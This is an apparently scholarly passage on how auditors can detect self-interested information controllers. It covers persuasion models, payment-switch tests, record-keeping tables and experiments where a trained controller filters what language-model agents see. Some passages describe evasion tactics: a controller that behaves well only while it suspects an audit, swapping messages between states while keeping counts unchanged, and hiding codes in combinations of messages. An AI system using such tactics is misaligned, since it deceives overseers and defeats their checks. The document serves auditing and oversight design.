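The two-road example shows how a self-interested controller can affect a group. As before, S takes 1 unit of time and R takes x units, where x is the share of travellers using R, plus 2 more after an accident. The cooperative policy lowers the average journey time from 1 to 0.875. Suppose the controller is instead a company that earns a fee for each traveller on one of the roads and doesn't care how long anyone's journey takes.

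If the fee comes from S, the company says nothing, because silence keeps every traveller on S in both states and the company can't earn more than that. Revealing any information would lose it customers. A traveller's beliefs have to average out to one half, so any informative policy must sometimes raise her probability of the good state above one half. An empty R would then look better to her than S, and she would switch to it.

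If the fee comes from R, the company would like to send people there even after an accident, but obedience stops it. Let g be the share of travellers to whom it recommends R in the good state, and b the share in the bad state. In the good state, R costs g, so each of these travellers saves 1 − g compared with S. In the bad state, R costs b + 2, so each loses b + 1. Since the states are equally likely, travellers will follow the recommendation only if the savings cover the losses:

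g(1 − g) ≥ b(1 + b).

The left side is at most 1 − g and the right side is at least b, so b ≤ 1 − g, and g + b is at most 1. The company's average share of the traffic is half of g + b, so it is at most one half. It reaches one half only when g = 1 and b = 0, which is how travellers behave under full disclosure. If the company gained customers on bad days by hiding accidents, it would lose even more on good days.

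| What the controller wants | Its best policy | Share on R, good state | Share on R, bad state | Travellers' average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low travel costs | Recommend R to a random half in the good state | ½ | 0 | 0.875 |
| Fees from S | Silence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fees from R | Full disclosure | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The amount of information a controller withholds doesn't reveal its motive. The two companies care equally little about the travellers and leave them equally badly off, but the first tells them nothing and the second tells them everything. The cooperative controller withholds an amount between the two. A rule requiring full disclosure would stop the first company from profiting by withholding information, but it would also ban the only policy in the table that helps the travellers.

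### One policy, several objectives

An auditor who has worked out a controller's exact policy may still not know its goal. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations predict the same data. Silence on the two roads is consistent with a company that earns fees from S, but in Hirshleifer's farming example, the farmers themselves would pay for silence before trading.

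In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender's payoff is a function of the receiver's belief. If the function is concave, new information that moves this belief up or down doesn't raise the sender's payoff on average, so silence is optimal. If it is convex, moving the belief helps the sender on average, so full disclosure is optimal. Infinitely many functions have each shape, so many objectives fit either policy, and an auditor who observes one can infer only the general shape of the sender's payoff.

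Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a controller may share less when its interests are closer to those of the agents. Suppose the judge's preferences move towards the prosecutor's, so that she is now willing to convict when the probability of guilt is 0.4. He can now obtain "guilty" reports for 75 of every 100 defendants, including 45 innocent ones, and she will convict them all. The investigation becomes less informative because he needs less evidence to persuade her.

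*Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) studies a traffic planner that tries to minimize expected travel time by sending private route recommendations that travellers are willing to follow. The paper finds that the planner can reach the best possible traffic pattern more easily when road conditions vary more. The authority in *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* also guides travellers between two parallel routes, but aims to limit the traffic that spills over onto a chosen route. A city might want this to protect a residential street, and a toll company might want it because it owns the other road. If both wanted to limit the spillover equally strongly and cared about nothing else, they would choose the same policy.

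Observing a controller's policy still narrows down its possible goals. Silence on the two roads rules out a controller that earns fees only from R and one trying to minimize travel costs. These inferences depend on the auditor knowing the payoffs and on the controller being good at pursuing its goal. A well-meaning controller that has not discovered the private recommendations would also appear to be protecting fees from S.

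### Switching the payment

An auditor can learn more by varying the controller's objective, as in the test of intent described earlier. One half of that test, the payment-switch test, changes only what the controller earns. The auditor then lets the controller choose its policy again and compares the new policy with the old one in every state. If the fee moves from S to R, a company that cares only about fees switches from silence to full disclosure, while a controller that cares only about travel costs keeps recommending R to half the travellers on good days.

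Many controllers will fall between these extremes. Suppose a controller cares about the travellers' total cost but also receives a fee for each user of S, worth 0.2 in the same units. On good days, it chooses x to minimize x² + (1 − x) − 0.2(1 − x), which gives x = 0.4. If it receives the fee for users of R instead, x rises to 0.6. In both cases, the travellers' average cost on a good day is 0.76, compared with 0.75 under the best policy. Switching the fee from S to R therefore moves a fifth of all travellers to R, even though either fee does them little harm. The auditor has to measure the harm separately, by comparing the agents' payoffs under each policy.

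A controller may be self-interested even if its policy stays the same when its reward changes. Doubling the prosecutor's reward for each conviction would not change his investigation, because he already wants as many convictions as possible. Rewarding him for acquittals instead would change it, since he could then do best by investigating nothing. To detect self-interest, the auditor has to change which outcomes the controller prefers, and even that is not always enough.

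Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which a large change in a lobbyist's preferences leaves his disclosure policy unchanged. The lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician, who wants to choose the socially best policy, ω. This lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed position above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much his ideal depends on ω. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the chosen policy and their own ideal. The lobbyist's best study reveals everything if α is above one half and nothing if α is below it.

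The position ω* has no effect on that choice. The politician's average policy equals the average value of ω whatever the study reveals, so making ω* more extreme lowers the lobbyist's expected payoff by the same amount under every study. An auditor could move ω* from 2 to 20, see no change in what the lobbyist disclosed, and wrongly conclude that he had no stake in the outcome. Varying α would reveal his stake, but the auditor would have to know to try that.

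There are also practical limits. A trained controller with fixed parameters won't react to a new reward unless someone retrains it, and the retrained copy may differ in other ways. An auditor usually can't change how a company earns its money. The company may change its own fees, but it will often change prices or products at the same time, which also alters the agents' payoffs.

A controller that recognizes the test can also pass it on purpose. If the fee-earning company suspects that an auditor has arranged the switch, its best plan is to recommend R to half the travellers on good days until the auditor leaves. Auditors can make this harder by using payment changes that happen in normal operation. They can also compare the controller's policy during the test with records of its policy on ordinary days, which would expose a controller that behaves well only when its payment changes in an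 unusual way.

### Keeping agents ignorant of one another

Besides hiding facts about the world, such as an accident or a defendant's guilt, a controller can limit what agents learn about one another. In *The Architecture of Illusion*, Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) model agents that differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-0 agents choose at random. Each higher-level agent assumes that everyone else reasons less deeply than it does, forms a belief about how common each lower level is, and picks its best response.

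The controller sets a transparency parameter p, which is above 0 and at most 1. If f(h) is the true share of agents at level h, an agent at level k believes that the share is

gₖ(h) = pᵏ⁻ʰ f(h) / Σₗ pᵏ⁻ˡ f(l),

where the sum runs over all levels below k. With p = 1, the agent knows the true proportions of the levels below it. With a smaller p, it sees mostly agents just below its own level and takes them to be typical. A platform could lower p by filling people's feeds with others like themselves.

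Suppose the levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. With p = 1, a level-3 agent correctly believes that 31 percent of the agents below it are at level 2, but with p = 0.5, it believes that 53 percent are. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that, when the true mean is τ, the beliefs of very deep reasoners approach a Poisson distribution with mean τ/p. At p = 0.5, then, even the deepest reasoners think the population's mean level is about twice what it is.

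A controller that wants agents to work harder can benefit from this mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider games in which each agent works harder when it expects others to work harder, and in which deeper reasoners put in more effort. Total effort then rises as p falls, a result they call the Escalation Principle. In their example of a crowdsourcing contest, the strongest participants ease off when a full leaderboard shows that most of their rivals are weak. If the platform shows each of them only close rivals, they keep working hard.

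The theorem is about total effort, not the agents' welfare. If the prize is fixed, the extra work benefits the platform and leaves the participants worse off as a group. If they share in what the work produces, as contributors to an open-source project might, they may gain from it too. Ebrahimi and colleagues recommend limited visibility in both settings, so an auditor would need to know who receives the value of the work.

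They also calculate the best p for three planners with different goals:

| Planner's goal | Best transparency |
|---|---|
| Keep prices or bids low by making it harder for rivals to coordinate | The lowest p allowed |
| Keep everyone's choices close to a common target | p = 1 |
| Combine high average performance with variety, while limiting the cost of transparency | p ≈ 0.54 |

The 0.54 figure depends on the weights chosen for the calculation. The first planner's policy is more useful for the identification problem, because a contest platform that wanted free effort would choose the same minimum. The first planner's opacity also hurts the sellers and helps their customers, so whether it counts as cooperative depends on whether the customers' welfare matters.

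The most capable agents can lose the most from opacity. Ebrahimi and colleagues simulated 2,000 agents who tried to guess two thirds of the group's average guess and earned more the closer they came. When p was near 0, level-2 agents received about 2.5 times their proportional share of the rewards because their depth of reasoning suited the target. Agents at level 5 and above earned almost nothing because they prepared for rivals far more sophisticated than the real ones, but they became the most successful group as p approached 1. Levels 0 and 1 did badly throughout. An auditor who checked only whether opacity had harmed the weakest agents would therefore miss most of its effect.

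Behaviour alone may not reveal the opacity either. In a single round, a population with a mean reasoning depth of 1.5 and p = 0.5 can act much like one with a mean depth of 3 and p = 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues propose having the same people play twice, once seeing everyone's past choices and once seeing only their neighbours'. An analyst would then estimate the depth of reasoning in each condition as if p were 1. If the estimates were 1.5 when people saw everyone's choices and 3 when they saw only their neighbours', p in the second condition would be 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5. This experiment would measure how much the network distorts beliefs, but not why the controller built it that way.

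### Persuasion under a known policy

Unlike the contest participants, who mistake a filtered view for the whole population, the judge knows how the prosecutor chose the evidence. On one view, nobody has manipulated her, because she hears only true reports, understands their purpose and is free to ignore them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) treats Bayesian persuasion as a formal model of nudges, which influence a decision maker's beliefs without changing her options or payoffs. Kamenica and Gentzkow write that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

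This view is right that the judge is not deceived about the policy, but her freedom to ignore the reports guarantees only that she does no worse than she would without them. She makes 30 more mistakes per 100 cases than she would under full disclosure, and those mistakes harm innocent defendants who had no say in the matter. The prosecutor might reply that a perfect investigation would be expensive or impossible, but a controller that already has the facts can't say the same unless the agents would be unable to read or use those facts.

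Ordinary commerce raises the same difficulty. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a firm that decides how much a free trial will reveal to a customer who would not otherwise buy. The best trial for the firm convinces some customers that the product isn't for them and leaves the rest barely willing to buy. Customers know what the trial is and nobody lies to them, but on average they gain nothing from the product. Few people would call a free trial manipulation, and it may be better to say that the firm openly exploits its control over information.

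The guarantee also fails in groups. In Morris and Shin's model, a weak public signal left rational agents further from the truth than no signal would have, even though they fully understood it. A controller that gained from such errors could publish its policy, send only honest signals and still leave the agents worse off than if it had sent nothing.

Publishing a policy therefore prevents one kind of deception but does not make the policy cooperative. It ensures that a lone receiver does no worse than she would with no information, but only if the controller follows the published policy. If the prosecutor secretly reported every defendant as guilty while the judge still trusted the announced investigation, the judge would convict them all, though only 30 percent are guilty.

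## Theory: which records can expose a broken policy

If a prosecutor's announced investigation produces 60 "guilty" reports per 100 defendants, but he secretly reports every defendant as guilty, anyone who counts the reports will notice, even without knowing which defendants were guilty. Smaller departures take more reports to detect. Among 100 honest reports, the number of "guilty" ones has a standard deviation of about 5, so 65 would not be suspicious, but 6,500 out of 10,000 would be about ten standard deviations too many. A controller that expects someone to count its messages will therefore look for ways to tamper that don't change the counts.

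### Tampering that leaves the counts unchanged

In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) study a sender whose audience sees the frequency of each message but not how the sender chooses which message to send. For example, many universities publish their grade distributions but not how they decided each grade. The sender announces a policy and can depart from it only in ways that leave the frequency of each message unchanged. The policy is credible if no such departure would raise the sender's payoff, given how the audience responds to the messages.

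Lin and Liu's first example is a used-car seller whose numbers match the prosecutor's: 30 of every 100 cars are good, and a buyer will pay the fixed price only for a car with at least an even chance of being good. The seller gets 2 for any car she sells, 1 for a good car she keeps and nothing for a bad car she keeps. Her best announced policy passes all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, which earns her 120. But she could secretly fail the 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. Buyers would still see 60 passes and 40 fails, and she would earn 150, because she would sell as many cars as before and keep the good ones. Buyers who foresee this won't trust a pass, and Lin and Liu show that no credible policy in this example sells any cars.

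A school that grades its students faces the same numbers but has different incentives. It gets 2 when an employer hires an able student, 1 when the employer hires a weaker one, and nothing when a student isn't hired. If it gave an able student's pass to a weaker student, it would lose 1. The school's best policy is therefore credible, and employers can rely on it after seeing only the grade counts.

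The general condition is called cyclical monotonicity. Let v(s, a) be the controller's payoff when the state is s and the receiver takes action a. Take any list of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ) that occur under the policy, and move each action to the state before it in the list, with the first action going to the last state. The condition requires that no such rotation raises the controller's total payoff:

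Σᵢ v(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ v(sᵢ, aᵢ₊₁), where aₙ₊₁ = a₁.

A rotation doesn't change how often each action occurs, so nobody could detect it from the message counts. Conversely, any change that preserves the counts can be broken down into rotations or approximated by them. Lin and Liu prove that a credible policy and a receiver who responds optimally can produce a pattern of states and actions exactly when the pattern satisfies both this condition and obedience.

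With two pairs, the condition requires only that swapping the actions does not raise the sender's total utility. For the car seller, selling a good car and keeping a bad one is worth 2 + 0 = 2, while keeping the good one and selling the bad one is worth 1 + 2 = 3, so the condition fails. For the school, the two sums are 2 + 0 = 2 and 0 + 1 = 1, so it holds. A better car gives the seller less reason to trade and the buyer more. When interests are opposed in this way, no credible policy conveys useful information. When the receiver has only two actions and both sides gain more from the higher action in better states, at least one of the sender's best policies is credible.

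If the controller's payoff depends only on the action, the two sums in the condition are always equal, and every obedient policy is credible. The prosecutor cares only about the number of convictions, so he neither gains nor loses by switching reports between guilty and innocent people. Publishing the count of "guilty" reports therefore removes his reason to tamper, but a small bribe from one guilty defendant would give him a new one.

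An auditor who knows the controller's payoffs can work out, before collecting any logs, whether checking message counts is enough to deter the controller from breaking its policy. If a rotation would raise the controller's payoff, the auditor needs to see which message was sent in each state.

Sometimes the controller itself would benefit from keeping that record. Lin and Liu apply their condition to the market for lemons, George Akerlof's 1970 model of trade in used cars. Buyers value every car more than its owner does but can't tell good cars from bad, so they offer a price based on average quality, and owners keep the best cars. A seller who could commit to a policy would reveal each car's quality and sell every car at its full value to buyers. But if buyers see only how many cars get each grade, she would be tempted to give some of the better cars' grades to slightly worse ones and keep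 the better cars. Because buyers know this, no credible policy earns her more than she could get by disclosing nothing, so an honest seller would want to be audited.

### Swapping messages on the two roads

The theorem concerns a single receiver, so the two-road example can only illustrate the idea. Suppose the controller announces the cooperative policy, which recommends R only in the good state and only to a random half of the travellers, but secretly sends the "take R" messages in the bad state instead. In the good state, everyone then takes S, at a cost of 1. In the bad state, half the travellers take R at a cost of 2.5 and the others take S at a cost of 1, for an average of 1.75. The overall average cost rises from 0.875 to 1.375, which is higher than the 1 under full disclosure or silence.

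The message counts are unchanged, with half the travellers hearing "R" on half the days. A company that earned a flat fee for each traveller on R would gain nothing from the swap, but a navigation company that sold advertising by the minute would earn 57 percent more, because people would spend that much longer on the road.

To expose the swap, an auditor needs a log that pairs each day's state with that day's message. A list of accident days and a separate monthly total of messages are not enough, since the swap changes neither. In a joint log, a single entry showing R recommended in the bad state exposes the swap, because the announced policy never recommends R in that state. If the announced policy sometimes sent each message in each state, the auditor would have to compare frequencies over many days.

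The entry for the state must also come from a source other than the controller, which could otherwise record an accident day as a clear one. Journey times offer one check. Under the announced policy, a traveller who hears "R" always has a journey of 0.5, so she would know from a single journey of 2.5 that something was wrong.

### Favouring chosen clients

The controller can also break its promise without changing how many travellers it sends to R in either state. Suppose it still recommends R to half the travellers on good days, but always to the same half, its paying clients. Clients have a travel cost of 0.5 on good days and 1 on bad days, for an average of 0.75, while everyone else has a cost of 1 every day. The average over all travellers is still 0.875, and a log of states and messages looks the same as if the controller had kept its promise.

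Disobedience would not expose the scheme either, because travellers outside the group have no reason to disobey. Such a traveller always hears "S", so she learns nothing from it and thinks good and bad days are equally likely. Switching to R would leave her worse off by 0.5 on good days and 2 on bad ones, or 1.25 on average, so she stays on S even if she knows about the clients. She is no worse off than under full disclosure, but she has lost her chance of a place on the faster road, which the controller promised her in the announced policy and then sold.

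Only records broken down by agent can show favouritism. Under fair random assignment, a traveller has an even chance of hearing "R" on each good day, so the chance of hearing it on ten good days in a row is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Such a run is strong evidence of favouritism if the auditor suspected that traveller beforehand, but weak evidence if the auditor found the traveller by searching through 1,000 people, because about one of them would have such a record by luck.

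The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of clients checked. To keep the overall risk below 5 percent with 1,000 clients, the auditor should flag a client only if the record had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring, which takes 15 good days in a row. With a million clients, it takes 25. The auditor must also choose the days in advance, because searching 100 good days for a run of ten anywhere will turn one up in about 4 percent of honest records.

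Milder favouritism is harder to see in one person's record. A client whose chance of hearing "R" rises from 50 to 60 percent will receive about ten extra recommendations over 100 good days, only two standard deviations above chance. If the auditor can name a suspect group beforehand, such as 1,000 holders of a premium subscription, one good day may be enough to detect it. About 600 of them would hear "R" instead of 500, a difference of about six standard deviations.

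Even a log of states, messages and recipients can fail to reveal a code that uses a combination of two messages. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) models a receiver who already gets one message from another source and a sender who adds a second. An outside observer knows how each message alone depends on the state, but not how the two messages relate to each other, so the sender can hide extra information in the combination.

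In the two-road example, an app might show every traveller a blue or green banner and one of two greetings, each chosen by a coin flip. For a favoured client, it could pair blue with the first greeting and green with the second on good days, and reverse the pairs on bad days. The banner and the greeting would each still look random on their own, but a client who knew the code could take R on good days even when the official message was "S". To detect this, an auditor would have to log everything each client received and check combinations as well as single items.

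### Tests whose results stay hidden

A controller can follow its announced procedure exactly and then take further steps it didn't announce. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who commits to a public experiment and then may run more experiments in private, disclosing only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't learn of experiments whose results the sender withholds, and doesn't know how many the sender was able to run. The motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval. Dai and colleagues cite Merck, which delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

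In their example, the receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals that number. The receiver chooses 3 when the probability of the good state is above two thirds, 0 when below one third, and 2 in between. Suppose the public experiment leaves the probability at one half. The sender privately runs a second experiment that reveals the state, and discloses the result only if the state is good. An unsuspecting receiver then moves from 2 to 3 in the good state and stays at 2 in the bad one, even though every result she sees is true.

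A suspicious receiver treats silence as evidence of a bad result. Let q be the probability that the sender can run a second experiment. If every sender who can run one hides only bad results, the probability of the good state after silence is (1 − q)/(2 − q). This falls below one third once q is above one half, and the receiver then chooses 0. The receiver also chooses 0 when the sender had no second experiment to run, because it cannot tell that sender's silence from the silence of one hiding a bad result.

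Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by revealing any state that the receiver still considers possible. They focus on settings where the receiver's actions and the states can be ranked, and better states make higher actions more attractive. If the sender's best public experiment leads only to credible beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as with full commitment. The prosecutor's experiment meets this condition, because a judge who sees a "guilty" report already convicts, and one who sees an "innocent" report is already certain. If the experiment can lead to a belief that isn't credible, as in the example with three actions, then for some kinds of uncertainty about the sender's capacity, every equilibrium leaves the sender worse off than with full commitment.

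The result depends on what the receiver can believe after seeing unexpected evidence. In a similar model, Itai Arieli and Colin Stewart found that the sender can always reach the full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium. Their definition of equilibrium lets the receiver doubt a state even after unexpected evidence has proved it. Dai and colleagues rule this out.

If the receiver knows exactly how many extra experiments are possible, the problem disappears. The sender can run that many uninformative experiments, disclose them all, and so prove it has hidden nothing. An auditor can use the same idea by requiring a complete, numbered list of tests. If a program gathers facts by querying outside services, someone other than the controller could count the queries and ask for each result.

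A complete list must also describe how demanding each test was. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) shows that a sender who learns in private has an incentive to weaken the test behind a favourable message. In the paper's example, the prior probability that the state is good is 0.25. The sender gets 3 if the receiver's final belief that the state is good is at least 0.8, 1 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 if it is lower. She can send a certificate proving that the probability of the good state is at least 0.5.

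If the receiver could see the test, the sender would choose one that either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 0.8, and would earn 0.94 on average. When the test is hidden, she prefers a slightly weaker one because it lets her send the same certificate more often. The receiver therefore assumes only the minimum that the certificate guarantees, and the sender earns just 0.5. If the certificate instead requires a probability of at least 0.9, she earns 0.83. Here too, an honest sender gains from a better record. A count of messages could also help, since the test she would choose if the receiver could see it yields a certificate 31 percent of the time, while the weakest permitted test yields one 50 percent of the time.

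Checking each disclosed item for accuracy is not enough to expose a broken policy, however long the checking continues. In *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, Bird and Frug (2025) study an agent who chooses which data a decision maker sees in each period and can report only verifiable evidence. They find that the agent's selection can distort what she learns even in the long run, and they identify a condition that guarantees she learns.

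### Records of past accuracy

An auditor who can't see inside the controller may have only its track record to judge it by. A common test is whether its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that they match the true frequencies, but many policies pass. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) constructs two different, perfectly calibrated predictors for the same events. On the two roads, a controller that always forecasts a 50 percent chance of a good day is calibrated, and so is one that forecasts every day correctly. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that an expert who must pass such a test on past data can still choose forecasts strategically, and may gain more that way than by forecasting truthfully.

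Calibration gives the probability of each state after a given forecast, and message counts give how often the controller makes that forecast. When there are only two states, these determine the joint distribution of states and forecasts, so an auditor who has both can detect a switch from one calibrated policy to another.

The track record can also affect whether the controller keeps its promises. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, consider a seller who faces a new customer each period and whose only incentive to be honest is his reputation. One third of his goods are worth 3 to the customer and the rest are worth 1. The price is 2, and the seller earns 1 per sale. If he could commit to a policy, he would recommend all the good items and half of the bad ones, and sell two thirds of the time.

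With a full public history of recommendations and reviews, the recommender can't profit from that policy. Customers must punish him after a bad review by ignoring him for a while, or he would recommend everything. The punishment cancels what he gained by recommending the bad item. If reviews are always accurate, his average payoff is at most one third, which is what he would get by telling the truth. If reviews are right 90 percent of the time, it falls to 0.30, because customers sometimes punish him for honest advice.

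Best and Quigley find that a less detailed record can work better. A review site rates the seller "good" or "bad". It tests his reports statistically over a long period and switches the rating to "bad" for a fixed time if he fails. Customers see only the rating and don't know when the next test is due. The seller can then do almost as well as if he could commit. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, states that coarse summaries can support such policies without costly punishments.

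A cooperative controller could also benefit from this kind of record. In the two-road example, reviews of single decisions would count against it on every good day, but a test over many days would show that it had kept its promise. The same kind of record can also enforce a policy that does nothing for the agents. In Best and Quigley's model, the policy the seller would most like to commit to leaves his customers with no gain on average.

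There is some evidence that publishing message counts alone can change behaviour. In 2002, a self-regulatory body for US securities dealers required brokerages to disclose the mix of their recommendations. Best and Quigley cite studies finding that "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total when the rule took effect, and that prices then responded more strongly to them. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't alone separate the rule's effect from that of other market changes.

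### Comparing what different agents heard

Some tampering is invisible to each agent alone but obvious to two agents who compare what they saw. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study auctioneers who communicate with each bidder privately. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A winner who bids $100 and is charged $99 can't tell whether someone else bid $99 or the auctioneer made that bid up. Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, and an auction "credible" if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe departure.

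Akbarpour and Li's simplest example is a middleman who passes a seller's price to a buyer for a 10 percent commission. He can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. The seller's record and the buyer's record each look normal, so the markup can be detected only by comparing them. Akbarpour and Li quote an industry newsletter that describes the same problem in online advertising, where some exchanges raised the minimum price after the bids came in. Neither the advertisers nor the websites selling the space had all the data, so they could have caught an exchange doing this only by comparing what they had.

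The alternative is to choose rules that are hard to break safely. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so she can check the bill herself. In an ascending auction, an auctioneer who invents bids risks driving away the real bidders. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions about bidders, no revenue-maximizing auction can be credible, take all bids at once, and also make honest bidding the best strategy whatever others do, though it can have any two of these properties.

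Travellers in the two-road example must wait until the day is over to compare messages, since the policy fails if they share them before setting off. Because the policy is random, any run of "S" messages could be bad luck, so favouritism always has an innocent explanation, however unlikely. Akbarpour and Li note that replacing a random rule with a fixed one leaves fewer innocent explanations.

A public rota would do this here. Half the travellers would be eligible for R on odd days and the other half on even days, and the controller would recommend R to the eligible half only when the state was good. Travellers would still comply, because an ineligible traveller learns nothing from "S" and would expect a cost of 1.25 on R. The average cost would remain 0.875. Any eligible traveller who heard "S" on a day that turned out to be good would know that the controller had broken its promise, without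 needing statistics or anyone else's records.

The table matches each kind of record to the tampering it exposes, assuming that someone other than the controller keeps or verifies it.

| Record | Tampering it exposes | Tampering it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count of each message | Sending a message more or less often than announced | Swapping messages between states |
| Past forecasts and outcomes | Forecasts that don't match actual frequencies | A switch to another calibrated policy |
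| State and message together | Swapping messages between states | Favouring chosen clients |
| State, message and recipient together | Favouritism, given enough days or a group named in advance | Codes that combine several channels |
| Everything each recipient received, with the state | Codes that combine several channels | Tests whose results nobody received |
| Complete list of tests, with methods and results | Hidden results and weakened tests | Favouritism in who hears the results |
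| Records from several agents, compared afterwards | Inflated prices and conflicting accounts of the same facts | False statements about facts that none of the agents can check |

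## Experiments with controllers that decide what AI agents see

Experiments show how AI agents actually behave, whereas theories of disclosure usually assume that agents work out what each message implies and then act in their own interest. A language model may do neither. If it is told nothing about its neighbours, it may draw no conclusion from the silence, and if it sees other agents' moves, it may copy them even when copying hurts the group. Because the experimenters choose what to reward the controller for, they also know its objective, which is the hardest thing for an auditor to establish.

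### Hiding records to keep cooperation going

Chen and colleagues linked each pair of their 20 agents with a probability of one quarter, so an agent had about five neighbours on average. Linked agents played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, including 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. All the agents ran on Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. Their prompt listed the payoffs without naming the game. It also included an instruction to score as many points as possible and a note that they might meet the same partner several times.

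The controller was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method that shifts a program's choices toward those that have earned more reward. Its reward was the total score of all 20 agents. In each round, it chose one of four levels of information for each agent:

- nothing about the past
- the last pair of moves between the agent and its partner
- those moves, plus how often the agent and its partner had cooperated overall
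- those moves, plus how often the agent and all its neighbours had cooperated overall

Chen and colleagues used the first level only in the opening round, because agents would normally remember their last encounter. The controller could therefore hide a partner's long-run record but not its latest defection. They compared the controller with three fixed rules, over ten runs each.

| What agents saw after the first round | Average cooperation | Cooperation in the last round | Average total per pair | Share of interactions with one cooperator |
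|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the controller chose | 88% | 100% | 5.59 | 7% |
| Last moves and neighbours' records | 76% | 88% | 5.16 | 12% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% | 4.64 | 16% |
| Last moves and partner's record | 11% | 4% | 2.51 | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the others. A pair's total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. If c is the cooperation rate and m is the share of interactions with only one cooperator, the average total is 2 + 4c + m. For the controller, m = 5.59 − 2 − 4 × 0.88 = 0.07. Rounding in the published rates could move each value of m by about two percentage points.

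Showing partners' records did worst because it made it harder for agents to return to cooperation after a defection. Chen and colleagues tested single decisions 100 times each and found that, after a round with one cooperator, both players always defected next. After mutual defection, an agent that saw only the last moves cooperated 49 percent of the time, so two such agents had about a one in four chance of returning to mutual cooperation in any round, and they then kept cooperating. A long-run record, by contrast, keeps showing early defections, and most pairs had at least one because their opening moves were close to random. Each further defection made the record worse and gave the partner another reason to defect. Chen and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that a longer memory makes agents less forgiving.

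Information about neighbours' past behaviour can make agents more or less cooperative. After mutual defection, agents cooperated 29 percent of the time if the prompt described both them and their neighbours as cooperating "sometimes", compared with 49 percent without that information. If the prompt described both as cooperating "often", they cooperated every time. Two agents that had just cooperated with each other both defected after reading that they and their neighbours "rarely" cooperated.

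The controller learned to exploit this. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes the policy it followed in the journal version of the study. Early on, it sometimes showed agents only their latest moves, and it could show two partners different things. As cooperation spread, it mostly showed the neighbourhood's record. So it passed on good news about the neighbourhood and held back some of the bad. A rational agent that knew this would take a lack of information about its neighbours as a bad sign. The prompt that Chen and colleagues print doesn't mention a controller, and they don't report testing whether cooperation would survive if the agents knew about it.

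### Who might lose from a hidden record

A higher total score can still leave an agent worse off. In the earlier example, agent B scored 0 instead of 1 because it hadn't seen A's record. The preprint's main text reports averages and how often each pair of moves occurred, but not individual agents' scores, so it doesn't show which agents were worse off.

The averages limit how large the losses could have been. An agent averaged 2.80 points per interaction with the controller and 1.26 when everyone saw their partners' records. To end up below 1.26, an agent that otherwise had mutual cooperation would have to be exploited in 58 percent of its interactions. In a typical run, that same agent would have to be the one exploited in most of the interactions with one cooperator, which is unlikely when all 20 agents are copies of the same model. Interactions with one cooperator made up 7 percent of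 the total, and 2.5 of those 7 percentage points came from the opening round, when about half of all pairs had one cooperator by chance and there was no record to hide.

It is much more likely in a mixed population. Suppose one agent always defects, and its partner sees only the last moves and responds as Llama did in the tests. The partner cooperates about half the time after mutual defection and defects after being exploited, so the defector exploits it in about one round in three. The partner averages 0.67 points, while the defector averages 2.3. If the partner had seen the record and always defected, each would have scored 1. Hiding the record therefore raises the pair's total from 2 to 3 but lowers the partner's score by a third.

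Cooperation between agents may also harm people outside the game. Heydari warns that agents can coordinate in ways that raise profits for the people they represent and leave consumers worse off. For example, two competing shops that can undercut each other face a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means keeping prices high. A controller that increased their cooperation by hiding past price cuts would help them operate as a cartel.

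The agents' sensitivity to prompt wording also limits how far the result extends. Adding one sentence to the opening prompt, asking the model to act as if it were taking part in the scenario, moved it from always defecting to cooperating half the time. When the prompt gave cooperation rates as numbers, agents changed their behavior abruptly at about 70 percent, so Chen and colleagues replaced the numbers with words such as "often". A controller that could also choose the wording would have a second way to steer the agents.

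These percentages come from the 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the journal version, *Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2026) claim that the controller significantly improves cooperation over fixed rules, but they give no percentage there. Heydari, who worked on both versions, points out that the comparison leaves out the best predetermined schedule. A schedule that showed only the last moves for five rounds and the neighbours' records afterwards might do as well as the trained controller.

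### When seeing more makes a group do worse

Hiding records may help in a prisoner's dilemma but hurt in other games. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, compared six games. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba, played each game for 20 rounds. Every agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result, such as "the group sum was too high". An observation link let one agent see another's past moves, but never its payoffs. Ten agents can have up to 90 such links.

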